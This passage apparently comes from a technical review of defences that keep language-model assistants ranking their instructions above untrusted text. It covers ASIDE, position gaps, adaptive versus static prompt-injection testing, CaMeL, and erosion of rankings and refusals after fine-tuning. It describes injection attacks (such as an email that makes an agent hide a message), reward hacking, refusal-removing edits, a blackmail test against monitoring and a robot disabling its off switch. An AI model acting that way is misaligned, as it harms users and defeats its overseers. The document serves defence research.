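The dot product of the two pairs is −ab + ba, which is zero, so the word "battery" on a web page gets an embedding at right angles to the one it has in an instruction. The rotation preserves the embedding's length and the distances between data words, so the model can reuse much of what it learned about words in pretraining. The rotation also needs no new parameters.

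The researchers measured the benefit with a separation score. Among cases where a model follows an extra instruction placed with its other instructions, the score is the share in which it ignores the same instruction placed in the data. After fine-tuning without hostile examples, the rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over a standard model with marker tokens. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

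They also checked that the rotation itself was responsible. In a model trained with ASIDE, they gave the injected instruction unrotated embeddings while leaving its position in the data unchanged. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often.

ASIDE relies on the surrounding software to label text correctly. An email program can label every email as data, but the bicycle shop's customer may paste a web page into a message that also contains a real request. Zverev and colleagues tested only two roles and single exchanges, leaving longer conversations and rankings with more than two levels to later work.

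### Changing the position codes

Wang and colleagues marked the boundary between the system prompt and the user's message by changing the tokens' position numbers. If the last token of the system prompt has position k, the first token of the user's message normally has position k + 1. They gave it position k + 1 + d instead, with d set to 256 or 512, and numbered the following tokens in order from there. This puts every user token d positions further from every system token but leaves distances within each message unchanged.

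With the original training data, this raised resistance on the harder extraction benchmark from 33 to 62 per cent for Llama and from 70 to 92 per cent for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Performance on ordinary inputs hardly changed. But Llama's resistance to attempts to gain access without the password rose only from 33 to 37 per cent, and its resistance on the easiest benchmark fell from 90 to 85 per cent.

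For Llama, adding the swapped examples worked better than the gap on three of the four benchmarks and equally well on the fourth. The two methods also work together. With the swapped examples in the training data, the gap made both models less sensitive to sentences placed before the main instruction. The experiments had only one boundary to mark, between a system prompt and a single user message, whereas a conversation among customers, tools and the assistant has many. A gap by itself marks only a change of speaker.

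### What the architecture leaves to training

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee perfect resistance to prompt injection. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could recover a passage's source from its representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

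½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

The overlap is obvious for a token's embedding on its own, because "the" has the same embedding everywhere. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that hidden states also overlap, even though these reflect the surrounding text. That overlap is not inevitable, because a model can attend to a real marker earlier in the text that only the chat template can insert. The rest of the proof relies on finite training being unable to cover every way of encoding a message. The result rules out a guarantee for models of this kind but doesn't show that they must often fail. It doesn't apply when separate software decides which tools the model may use.

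Even perfect information about the source wouldn't be enough to stop a model from following instructions in data. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a classifier could tell instructions from data without error from the first layer, yet the model still followed many of the instructions in the data. The attacks' success rate fell from 13.6 to 4.1 per cent on one set of injection attacks, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent on another. A designer who changes the architecture therefore still needs conversations in which the style of the text doesn't match its true role, both to train the model and to test it.

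## Testing the ranking against hostile text

Prompt injection is the hardest test of an assigned ranking because the text is chosen by someone who wants the ranking to fail, whereas the designer chooses the conversations in tests with mismatched styles and markers. A stranger who wants the bicycle shop's assistant to promise 40 per cent off can keep rewriting a review page until the assistant does. The result therefore depends heavily on how much rewriting the test allows.

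### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test gives the model a fixed set of hostile texts and counts how many it obeys. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each text after seeing how the defended model responds.

Suppose one hostile wording in 10,000 gets past the shop's assistant. A static test with a fixed set of 500 wordings drawn at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no failures. An attacker who tried 30,000 random wordings would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and an attacker who learned from each response, as in an adaptive test, would probably need far fewer. The adaptive test looks for the worst text the attacker can find, rather than estimating the average failure rate over a set of texts as the static test does.

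*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the designer's rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and used automated methods to improve their attempts from feedback. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences.

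Two of the defences changed only the prompt. One marked the trusted text with delimiters, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the figures were 2 and 96 per cent. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four separate injection detectors more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

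Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so these figures don't correspond to a fixed number of attempts. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated attacker may still fail against people.

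A static test can also make a strong model look more secure than it is if the attacks were developed against weaker models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The researchers later ran a sample of the successful attacks on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test made only of those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, yet participants had successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

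Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

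1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95 per cent for 300. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose the shop's assistant performs 100 kinds of task and attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on average. If the rate is 1 per cent for every task, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one task has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the average is also 1 per cent if attacks always work on one task and never on the other 99. An attacker who picks one task at random then has a 1 per cent chance of success, however many attempts they make at it.

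Published results fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and that the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have been almost 100 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 9 per cent of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success in every scenario, but nine scenarios had none.

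The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. But a shop that notices 20 failed attempts can block the attacker before the next one.

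Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the email compromises ten agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run on the same model, the email may usually compromise none of them and occasionally hundreds.

### Injection rates in 2026

The competition's scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped to design them, and the organisers shared the full data with the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this in its final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini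 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn, because the attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that an earlier competition produced about one violation in every 25 conversations and that participants successfully attacked every agent.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions, has since built a fixed benchmark from competition attacks and developed an automated attacker called Shade. Anthropic reports results from the benchmark and from Shade. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for an August update of GPT-5.6. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's own benchmark of long office tasks, covers some newer models. For results reported by Anthropic,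 the table gives the figures without its additional injection detectors.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
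| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger version of Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stronger version of Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | 90.9% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, computer use | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | Anthropic |
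| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.8% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | Marked k = 5 | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | Marked k = 5 | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Office tasks | Marked k = 5 | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | Marked k = 5 | 2.4% | PromptArmor |

The label k = 5 can mean either the chance of at least one success in five attempts or an average over five runs. Under the first meaning, a result of 10 per cent would correspond to about 2 per cent per attempt if the attempts are independent. The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are about four percentage points either way, so the test doesn't establish which is more robust.

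Attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the test. The Decoder reported that they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, and 4.8 per cent of the time on a later version with new attacks and scenarios. When the stronger version of Shade attacked the model, 91 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the same coding scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers that test far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because an outside attacker normally doesn't know the target system in advance and risks detection with each attempt.

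Fable 5.1's results also include responses from an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests can redirect requests to it. In the stronger coding test, the classifiers redirected about 64 per cent of requests, and all the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, without a successful attack.

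That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifiers determined which requests it answered, and the attacks in those requests may have been easier to resist. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. A designer should test the whole system, with any fallback models switched on, because a customer's request may reach any of them.

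Anthropic's injection detectors inspect the text that tools return before the model acts on it. In the same coding test, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1's system from 57 to 13 per cent. But a persistent attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with 38 without the detectors.

In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level (roughly 3/n for n attempts with no successes). If the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are closer to 110 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 2.7 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test,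 which testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

According to OpenAI, about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In a direct attack, the user tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material from a tool, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. At that rate, 18 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, but McCauley and colleagues also found that models resisted tool text less reliably than user requests. A shop that tests its assistant only against hostile customer messages could therefore miss the greater risk from web pages.

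### Enforcing the ranking in software

A detector that is a trained model can be fooled, like the model it protects. Ordinary software can enforce part of the ranking regardless of what the model has learned. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by recording where each piece of data came from and limiting what that data can influence.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to look up a bicycle's range on a review page and email them the figure. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the customer's request, but not the page, and writes a short program to fetch the page, extract the range and email the result. A quarantined model reads the page and extracts the range. It can't use tools or send instructions back to the privileged model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the range with a tag that records its source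 and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the tags on its inputs against a policy that allows or denies it.

If the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to issue a discount code, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the program has no step that issues codes. The page can still influence the value the quarantined model returns, so if the program accepts any text as the range, the email could contain a false promise of 40 per cent off. The shop can prevent this by requiring the range to be a number.

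The tags protect against a different attack, which changes the program's data but not its steps. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to send their order history to the manufacturer at the address on the manufacturer's contact page. An attacker could edit that page to show their own address. The address carries a tag showing that it came from a web page, so the policy can block the assistant from sending private data to it.

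If the interpreter, tags and policy are all correct, untrusted text can't add a step to the program or send data anywhere the policy forbids. This holds however the attack is worded and whether or not the models resist it. Repeating an attempt at a forbidden action doesn't make it more likely to succeed, so the repeated-attempts formula doesn't apply to that action.

### What enforcement costs and what it misses

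*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) still expects some loss of usefulness but predicts it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The loss is likely to be greatest when the agent can't know the steps in advance. If a customer writes "do the battery reset the way this page describes", the privileged model has to write its program without reading the page. Letting the page supply the steps would give the page the influence that CaMeL is meant to remove. A strict policy can also block legitimate requests. A customer may want their order history sent to the address on the contact page, and the shop would have to ask for confirmation or refuse. AgentDojo's average doesn't measure how often the shop's own customers make such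 requests.

Later systems extend the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts it to groups of agents that work together. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Such a rule might require a customer's confirmation before any refund. Checking the whole program first can keep the interpreter from carrying out two steps and then having to block the third.

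These safeguards don't prevent the assistant from passing on false information. If the review page gives the bicycle's range as 200 kilometres when it is really 100, the quarantined model can extract the figure correctly and the interpreter can email it without breaking any rule, because the page contains no instruction and the customer asked for its figure. The tag lets the assistant name the source in its reply, but it doesn't show how reliable the page is.

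The shop can write a policy that accepts range figures only from the manufacturer's data sheet. This effectively sets the trust weight of every other source to zero for those figures, so the assistant will repeat any mistake in the data sheet. A rule that only allows or denies tool calls can't apply an intermediate weight, such as an α of 0.3 for the review page, because that requires judging the evidence.

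Omissions raise the same problem. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hostile email is written to make the agent mark an important message as read and leave it out of the summary. CaMeL can prevent the agent from marking the message as read if the program has no such step. But if a quarantined model reads all the emails together and writes the summary, the hostile email can still influence what the summary leaves out. Having the quarantined model summarise each email separately would stop one email from affecting another's summary, but the program would then need another way to decide which emails are urgent.

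Like ASIDE, CaMeL relies on correct source labels. If a customer pastes a stranger's web page into their request, the privileged model may include the stranger's instructions in the program. The shop could ask customers to submit pages as links or attachments, so its software can tag them as untrusted before either model reads them.

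## Checking the weights again after further training

Retraining a model doesn't change rules in outside software, but it may change a trust weight inside the model. If the bicycle shop fine-tunes its assistant on conversations about repairs, the shop needs to know whether the assistant still ranks the system prompt above the customer, as it had learned to do before.

Further training often weakens trained behaviour of this kind, and a few examples of the opposite behaviour can weaken it a great deal. But the evidence for this comes mostly from related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a trained instruction hierarchy before and after further training.

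### The before-and-after test

The designer saves a copy of the model before the fine-tuning and runs the same prompts through both copies. Say the assistant sides with the shop in 90 of 100 conflicts before and 70 after. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use a measure called preservation, the share of an earlier change that remains. For a ranking it would be

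preservation = (score after − score without the weight) ÷ (score before − score without the weight)

If a copy that never had hierarchy training sides with the shop in 40 conflicts, preservation is (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 60 per cent.

This assumes that the repair conversations would have left the untrained copy at 40. The designer should fine-tune that copy on those conversations too. If it rises to 60, only 10 of the 50 points that hierarchy training added remain, and preservation is 20 per cent.

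The correction can matter. Glass and colleagues edited five models to make their answers shorter, which cut the average length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After a round of reinforcement learning, the edited models averaged 59.4 tokens, while the same training shortened the unedited models' answers to 95.9. The gap between them shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, about 77 per cent of its original size, though the edit would seem to have survived completely if only the edited models were measured.

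Another control tests whether the content of the new data caused the loss. The designer takes a copy that already has the weight and trains it on neutral text, matching the amount of text in the repair conversations. If this copy loses as much of the weight as the copy trained on repair conversations, any further training would probably have caused the loss.

Keeping the prompts fixed makes small changes easier to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares releases on disallowed content with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. In the shop's case, a fall from 90 to 70 might consist of 24 prompts that got worse and 4 that got better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tests. Training runs also differ by chance, so the designer should repeat the fine-tuning a few times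 if the budget allows.

The test has to measure general ability too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares publicly available fine-tuned models with the Llama and Qwen chat models they came from. The fine-tuned models averaged about nine points lower on general ability in both families. Needless refusal also worsened by an average of 20 points in the Qwen family. Either change can distort a score on conflicts, so both copies also need to be tested on the control prompts that contain no conflict.

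Each pair of ranks needs its own test prompts, because *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites a finding by McCauley and colleagues that following the system prompt over the user doesn't predict resistance to tool text. Belief also needs a separate set of prompts, which the designer uses to compare α before and after the further training, with the same claims under the same source names.

### What developers have reported about rankings

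The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the reports OpenAI publishes with its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of the hierarchy. In one, a user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt. In the other, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system prompt forbids it. OpenAI noted "regressions in performance for gpt-5-main", the successor to GPT-4o, and promised a fix.

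A new model can improve on one part of a trust ranking and get worse on another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted injections in email connectors better than its predecessor but did slightly worse on injections in function call results. OpenAI also reports that four successive Instant models scored 0.561, 0.992, 0.990 and 0.992 on a test of attacks through connectors, so resistance held steady over the last three.

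These comparisons are between releases, which may differ in their data, starting model and safety training. OpenAI took the GPT-5.4 test attacks from the same collection as the model's training data, so the model had already trained on similar attacks. Steady scores show that a company can maintain a ranking from one release to the next, but not that the ranking would have lasted without maintenance.

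Evidence on reasoning-focused training is also indirect. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that such training often makes models worse at meeting a user's constraints while solving mathematics problems, and Ren, He and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Beyond the Trade-off*. Because the instructions came from only one source, these results show a general decline in instruction following, not the loss of a ranking among sources.

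### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have studied refusal much more closely than source ranking. Developers usually train both late, and both have to hold against a user's request, but a model can refuse harmful requests reliably and still rank its sources badly.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics, code or classifying film reviews by sentiment. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to navigate websites and write code completed more tasks, but also carried out more harmful ones and refused less often.

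Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, compared ten chat models with versions that other developers had adapted for areas such as medicine, finance and the Korean language. Attempts to get round the models' refusals succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on the originals and 53.8 per cent on the adapted versions. The rate rose in nine pairs and fell in one, a Russian-language model. The size of the change varied greatly. The rate for Phi-4-mini rose from 25.7 to 58.0 per cent in its adapted version, and without that pair the average rise would be 6.8 points instead of 9.3. The comparison had no control trained on neutral data, so it can't show which features of the adaptation caused the change.

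### Training that opposes the earlier change

Glass and colleagues also tested how well a change survives training on data that opposes it. They edited the parameters of the same five models to remove a direction in the hidden states associated with refusal. The models then refused 6 per cent of harmful requests, down from 90. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on general sample replies, about 0.1 per cent of which were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61 per cent, and the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect.

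In a separate round of reinforcement learning, the edit lost only 2 per cent of its effect. The two rounds used different data, and the second included no sample refusals to imitate, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens the edit less.

On average, further training restored only 0.4 per cent of what the edit had removed from the parameters, even where refusal had largely returned. The models apparently produced the old behaviour in a different way. A designer who finds that the relevant parameters have hardly changed therefore can't conclude that the weight assigned to a source has lasted.

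Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also found that a small amount of opposing data could override something a model had learned from many documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of seven rules. They then taught it the dispatcher's job with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

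The researchers repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. In ordinary chat, it still answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a test made up only of questions about its principles would have missed the change.

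Some effects of early training last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more text about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining improved models' behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this using a model similar to o4-mini and reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on as many about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three had similar general ability afterwards.

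On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy still did best and the second worst. In chat, the good and bad documents made no consistent difference, and when the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The later training may have removed the effect in these settings, or the effect may never have extended to them. Either way, the shop would have reason to test real customer conversations as well as questions that resemble the training data.

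### "Shallow Beliefs"

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a belief taught through documents could control what a model learned later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier work had prevented this spread by telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in that exercise.

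The researchers tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view by every measure they used. It defended the view in debates, kept it under hostile prompting and judged examples of its own cheating more favourably.

Both models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, where cheating earned the reward. The model that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misaligned behaviour in four runs, while the model that had not read them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five. If the documents made no difference, all four runs would outscore the other five only once in 126 times, so the documents apparently made the outcome worse. A prompt during the reinforcement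 learning did prevent the misaligned behaviour from spreading, with scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

Part of the gap may have existed earlier, because the documents alone raised the model's score on one test, which involved blackmail to stop a monitoring system. But the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. When they used documents to create a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, the model did take on those views after it learned to cheat. If trust weights behave similarly, documents praising an unfamiliar manufacturer might influence later training more than documents meant to reverse the model's opinion of a famous newspaper. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't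 measure trust in sources.

### Why later training weakens a weight

One cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on a new task. If the gradients of a repair conversation and a hierarchy example point in opposing directions, a training step on the conversation raises the loss on the example, and nothing in the repair data corrects this.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed reasons why refusals are so easily lost. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small share of the parameters. The much larger pretraining data may also pull the model back towards its older behaviour. The format of harmless data could matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation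 tended to do the most damage.

Later training can also reward the model for ignoring a source. If the shop scores conversations by whether they end in a sale, replies that offer a forbidden discount will often score highly, and reinforcement learning will make them more common. Training would similarly weaken the model's reliance on a source for information if it used exercises in which the quoted manual is usually irrelevant and the model does better by disregarding it.

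A weight can weaken even when most of the new data is compatible with it, because compatible data may do nothing to maintain it. In the trading-ship experiment, 8,028 of the 8,192 examples fitted both motives, and the other 164 all favoured profit over the charter. When Baines and colleagues made 10 per cent of the examples favour each motive and left the rest ambiguous, both motives weakened.

Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks also weakened the charter's effect, though the reward favoured neither motive. In a smaller model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of 34 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning. This may be because the cheapest choice was easier to find than the one that satisfied the charter. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheaper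 option.

Before it trains, the shop should look for these causes by counting the conversations in the new data in which the customer and the system prompt conflict, and recording which side each reply takes. A thousand polite conversations about brakes contain no evidence about the ranking, but 20 in which an employee made an exception for a customer could change it. The count also helps distinguish this loss of trust from the fading of loss weights, which can happen without opposing data, and from a justified loss of trust in a source that has made mistakes.

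### Drift within one conversation

A ranking can also weaken during a long conversation, even though the parameters stay the same. Kariyappa and Suh saw this when Gemma, after several harmless exchanges, stopped obeying an instruction to answer in English. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer. It also mentions a collapse between the 5th and 20th turns, but that range comes from an illustrative example in a blog, not from a measurement.

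This drift is reversible. If the assistant promises a discount on the 15th turn, the designer can repeat the request in a new conversation. If the assistant refuses there, the length or content of the old conversation caused the failure. If it still promises the discount, the designer should go back to the saved copies.

Fine-tuning could also make a model drift earlier in a conversation, which single-question tests would miss. The before-and-after prompts should therefore include conversations of several lengths. OpenAI similarly uses simulated users in its mental health tests because some problems emerge only over a long exchange.

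Repeating the rule late in the conversation can help, and so can methods that adjust the model while it runs. *IHDec* (2026) proposes changing how the model selects each word so that the hierarchy holds over many turns. *TrustMI* (2026) describes shifting the model's hidden states to raise or lower its reliance on a source. The designer can switch such an adjustment off, but it may also change how much the model relies on other sources. When the *TrustMI* researchers lowered reliance on the user alone, the success rate of injections through tools against Qwen3.5-9B rose from 14.3 to 21.2 per cent. They suggest that a model that trusts the user less may rely more on its tools. Lowering reliance on both the user and tool output reduced successful attacks in all six models they tested.

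### Repairing a weight

The most direct way to protect a ranking is to mix examples that teach it into the later training. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) cites earlier work that did this with safety examples. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that the result depends on how many old examples the developer keeps and which ones, and that a poor choice leads to further forgetting.

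The examples need to cover every rule that matters. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning, and models learned those five fully even if they had previously been trained only on unrelated documents. They followed the other two much less. Earlier training on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and Gemma-3-27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. A shop that mixes in only examples of conflicts about discounts can't count on them to protect its rule about customers' addresses.

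Another option is regularisation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × distance from the earlier model

A larger λ protects more of the old behaviour but slows learning of the new task. If the penalty measures the distance between parameters, the results from Glass and colleagues suggest that it could miss a large change in behaviour. Measuring the distance between the two models' replies to conflicting instructions would address the ranking more directly. Training only a small set of added parameters, a popular method called LoRA, also limits how the model can change, but *Robust Policy Optimization* cites evidence that it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

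When training data contains behaviour the designer doesn't want to spread, the designer can add a prompt during training that explains it. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that this kept nearly all the ability gained from ordinary fine-tuning and left models considerably less vulnerable to attack. If the shop trains on old conversations in which employees gave discounts, it could add a line to the system prompt that authorises the discount. The reply then follows the system prompt, so the example no longer teaches the model to override it. Nobody seems to have measured how well this protects a ranking of sources.

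The developer can also retrain the ranking afterwards. Behrouzi and colleagues used this approach for refusals in the ten adapted models. They identified the parts of each original model that responded most to harmful requests and retrained only those parts in the adapted version, using harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful replies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53.8 to 0.8 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent in the original models. The attack success rate covers only harmful requests, so the designer would have to check separately for needless refusals.

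The measured gains in following a ranking of sources come from models that had not first lost such a ranking. The hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's resistance to adaptive human attackers from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. In *TRACER* (2026), three passes through training data about tool output cut the success rate of injections from 59.4 to 15.0 per cent. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning and preference training made Llama 3.1 8B better than GPT-4o-mini at following system prompts. Stating the hierarchy only in the prompt helps little by comparison, according to work that Zeng and colleagues cite.

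Retraining should come after the other changes, because any later round could weaken the ranking again. Retraining can also damage what the shop wanted from the fine-tuning, so the designer needs to rerun both the repair questions and the conflicts.

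## Deciding what a model should do when its authority may be wrong

Retraining a model to follow its designers' ranking of sources helps only if the model was wrong to depart from it. Designated authorities make mistakes, and a system that notices a mistake may have good reason to give that authority less weight. When the system is deciding what to believe, this is ordinary updating on a source's record. Deciding whether to obey is harder, because a system that obeys only when it already agrees is not really under the source's authority.

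### What an uncertain system gains by asking

Suppose the bicycle shop lets its assistant cancel orders, and a customer has ordered a battery that the assistant thinks won't fit. The assistant can cancel the order, leave it alone, or propose the cancellation to the shop's manager and wait.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the same choice for a robot with an off switch. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce what it intends and wait, so that the person can either let it go ahead or switch it off. The case for waiting has four premises:

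1. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.
2. The robot is unsure whether its action would be good for the person.
3. The person tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones.
4. The person's decision is the only further evidence the robot can get.

If the person never errs, they will approve good actions and stop bad ones, so waiting for approval is at least as good as either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, even if it is 99 per cent sure that it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists similar premises, including that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

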